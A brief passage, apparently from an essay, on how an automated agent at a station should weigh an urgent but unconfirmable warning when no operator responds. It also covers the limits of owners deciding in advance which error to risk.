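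This arrangement handles most unfamiliar warnings if there is time to check them. It doesn't settle what the agent should do when a warning is urgent, no other instrument can confirm it and no operator responds. The agent must act on a source it has no reason to trust or wait and risk a burst pipe. The station's owners can decide in advance which error to risk by estimating the cost of a false shutdown, but they can't do this for a danger nobody has thought of.
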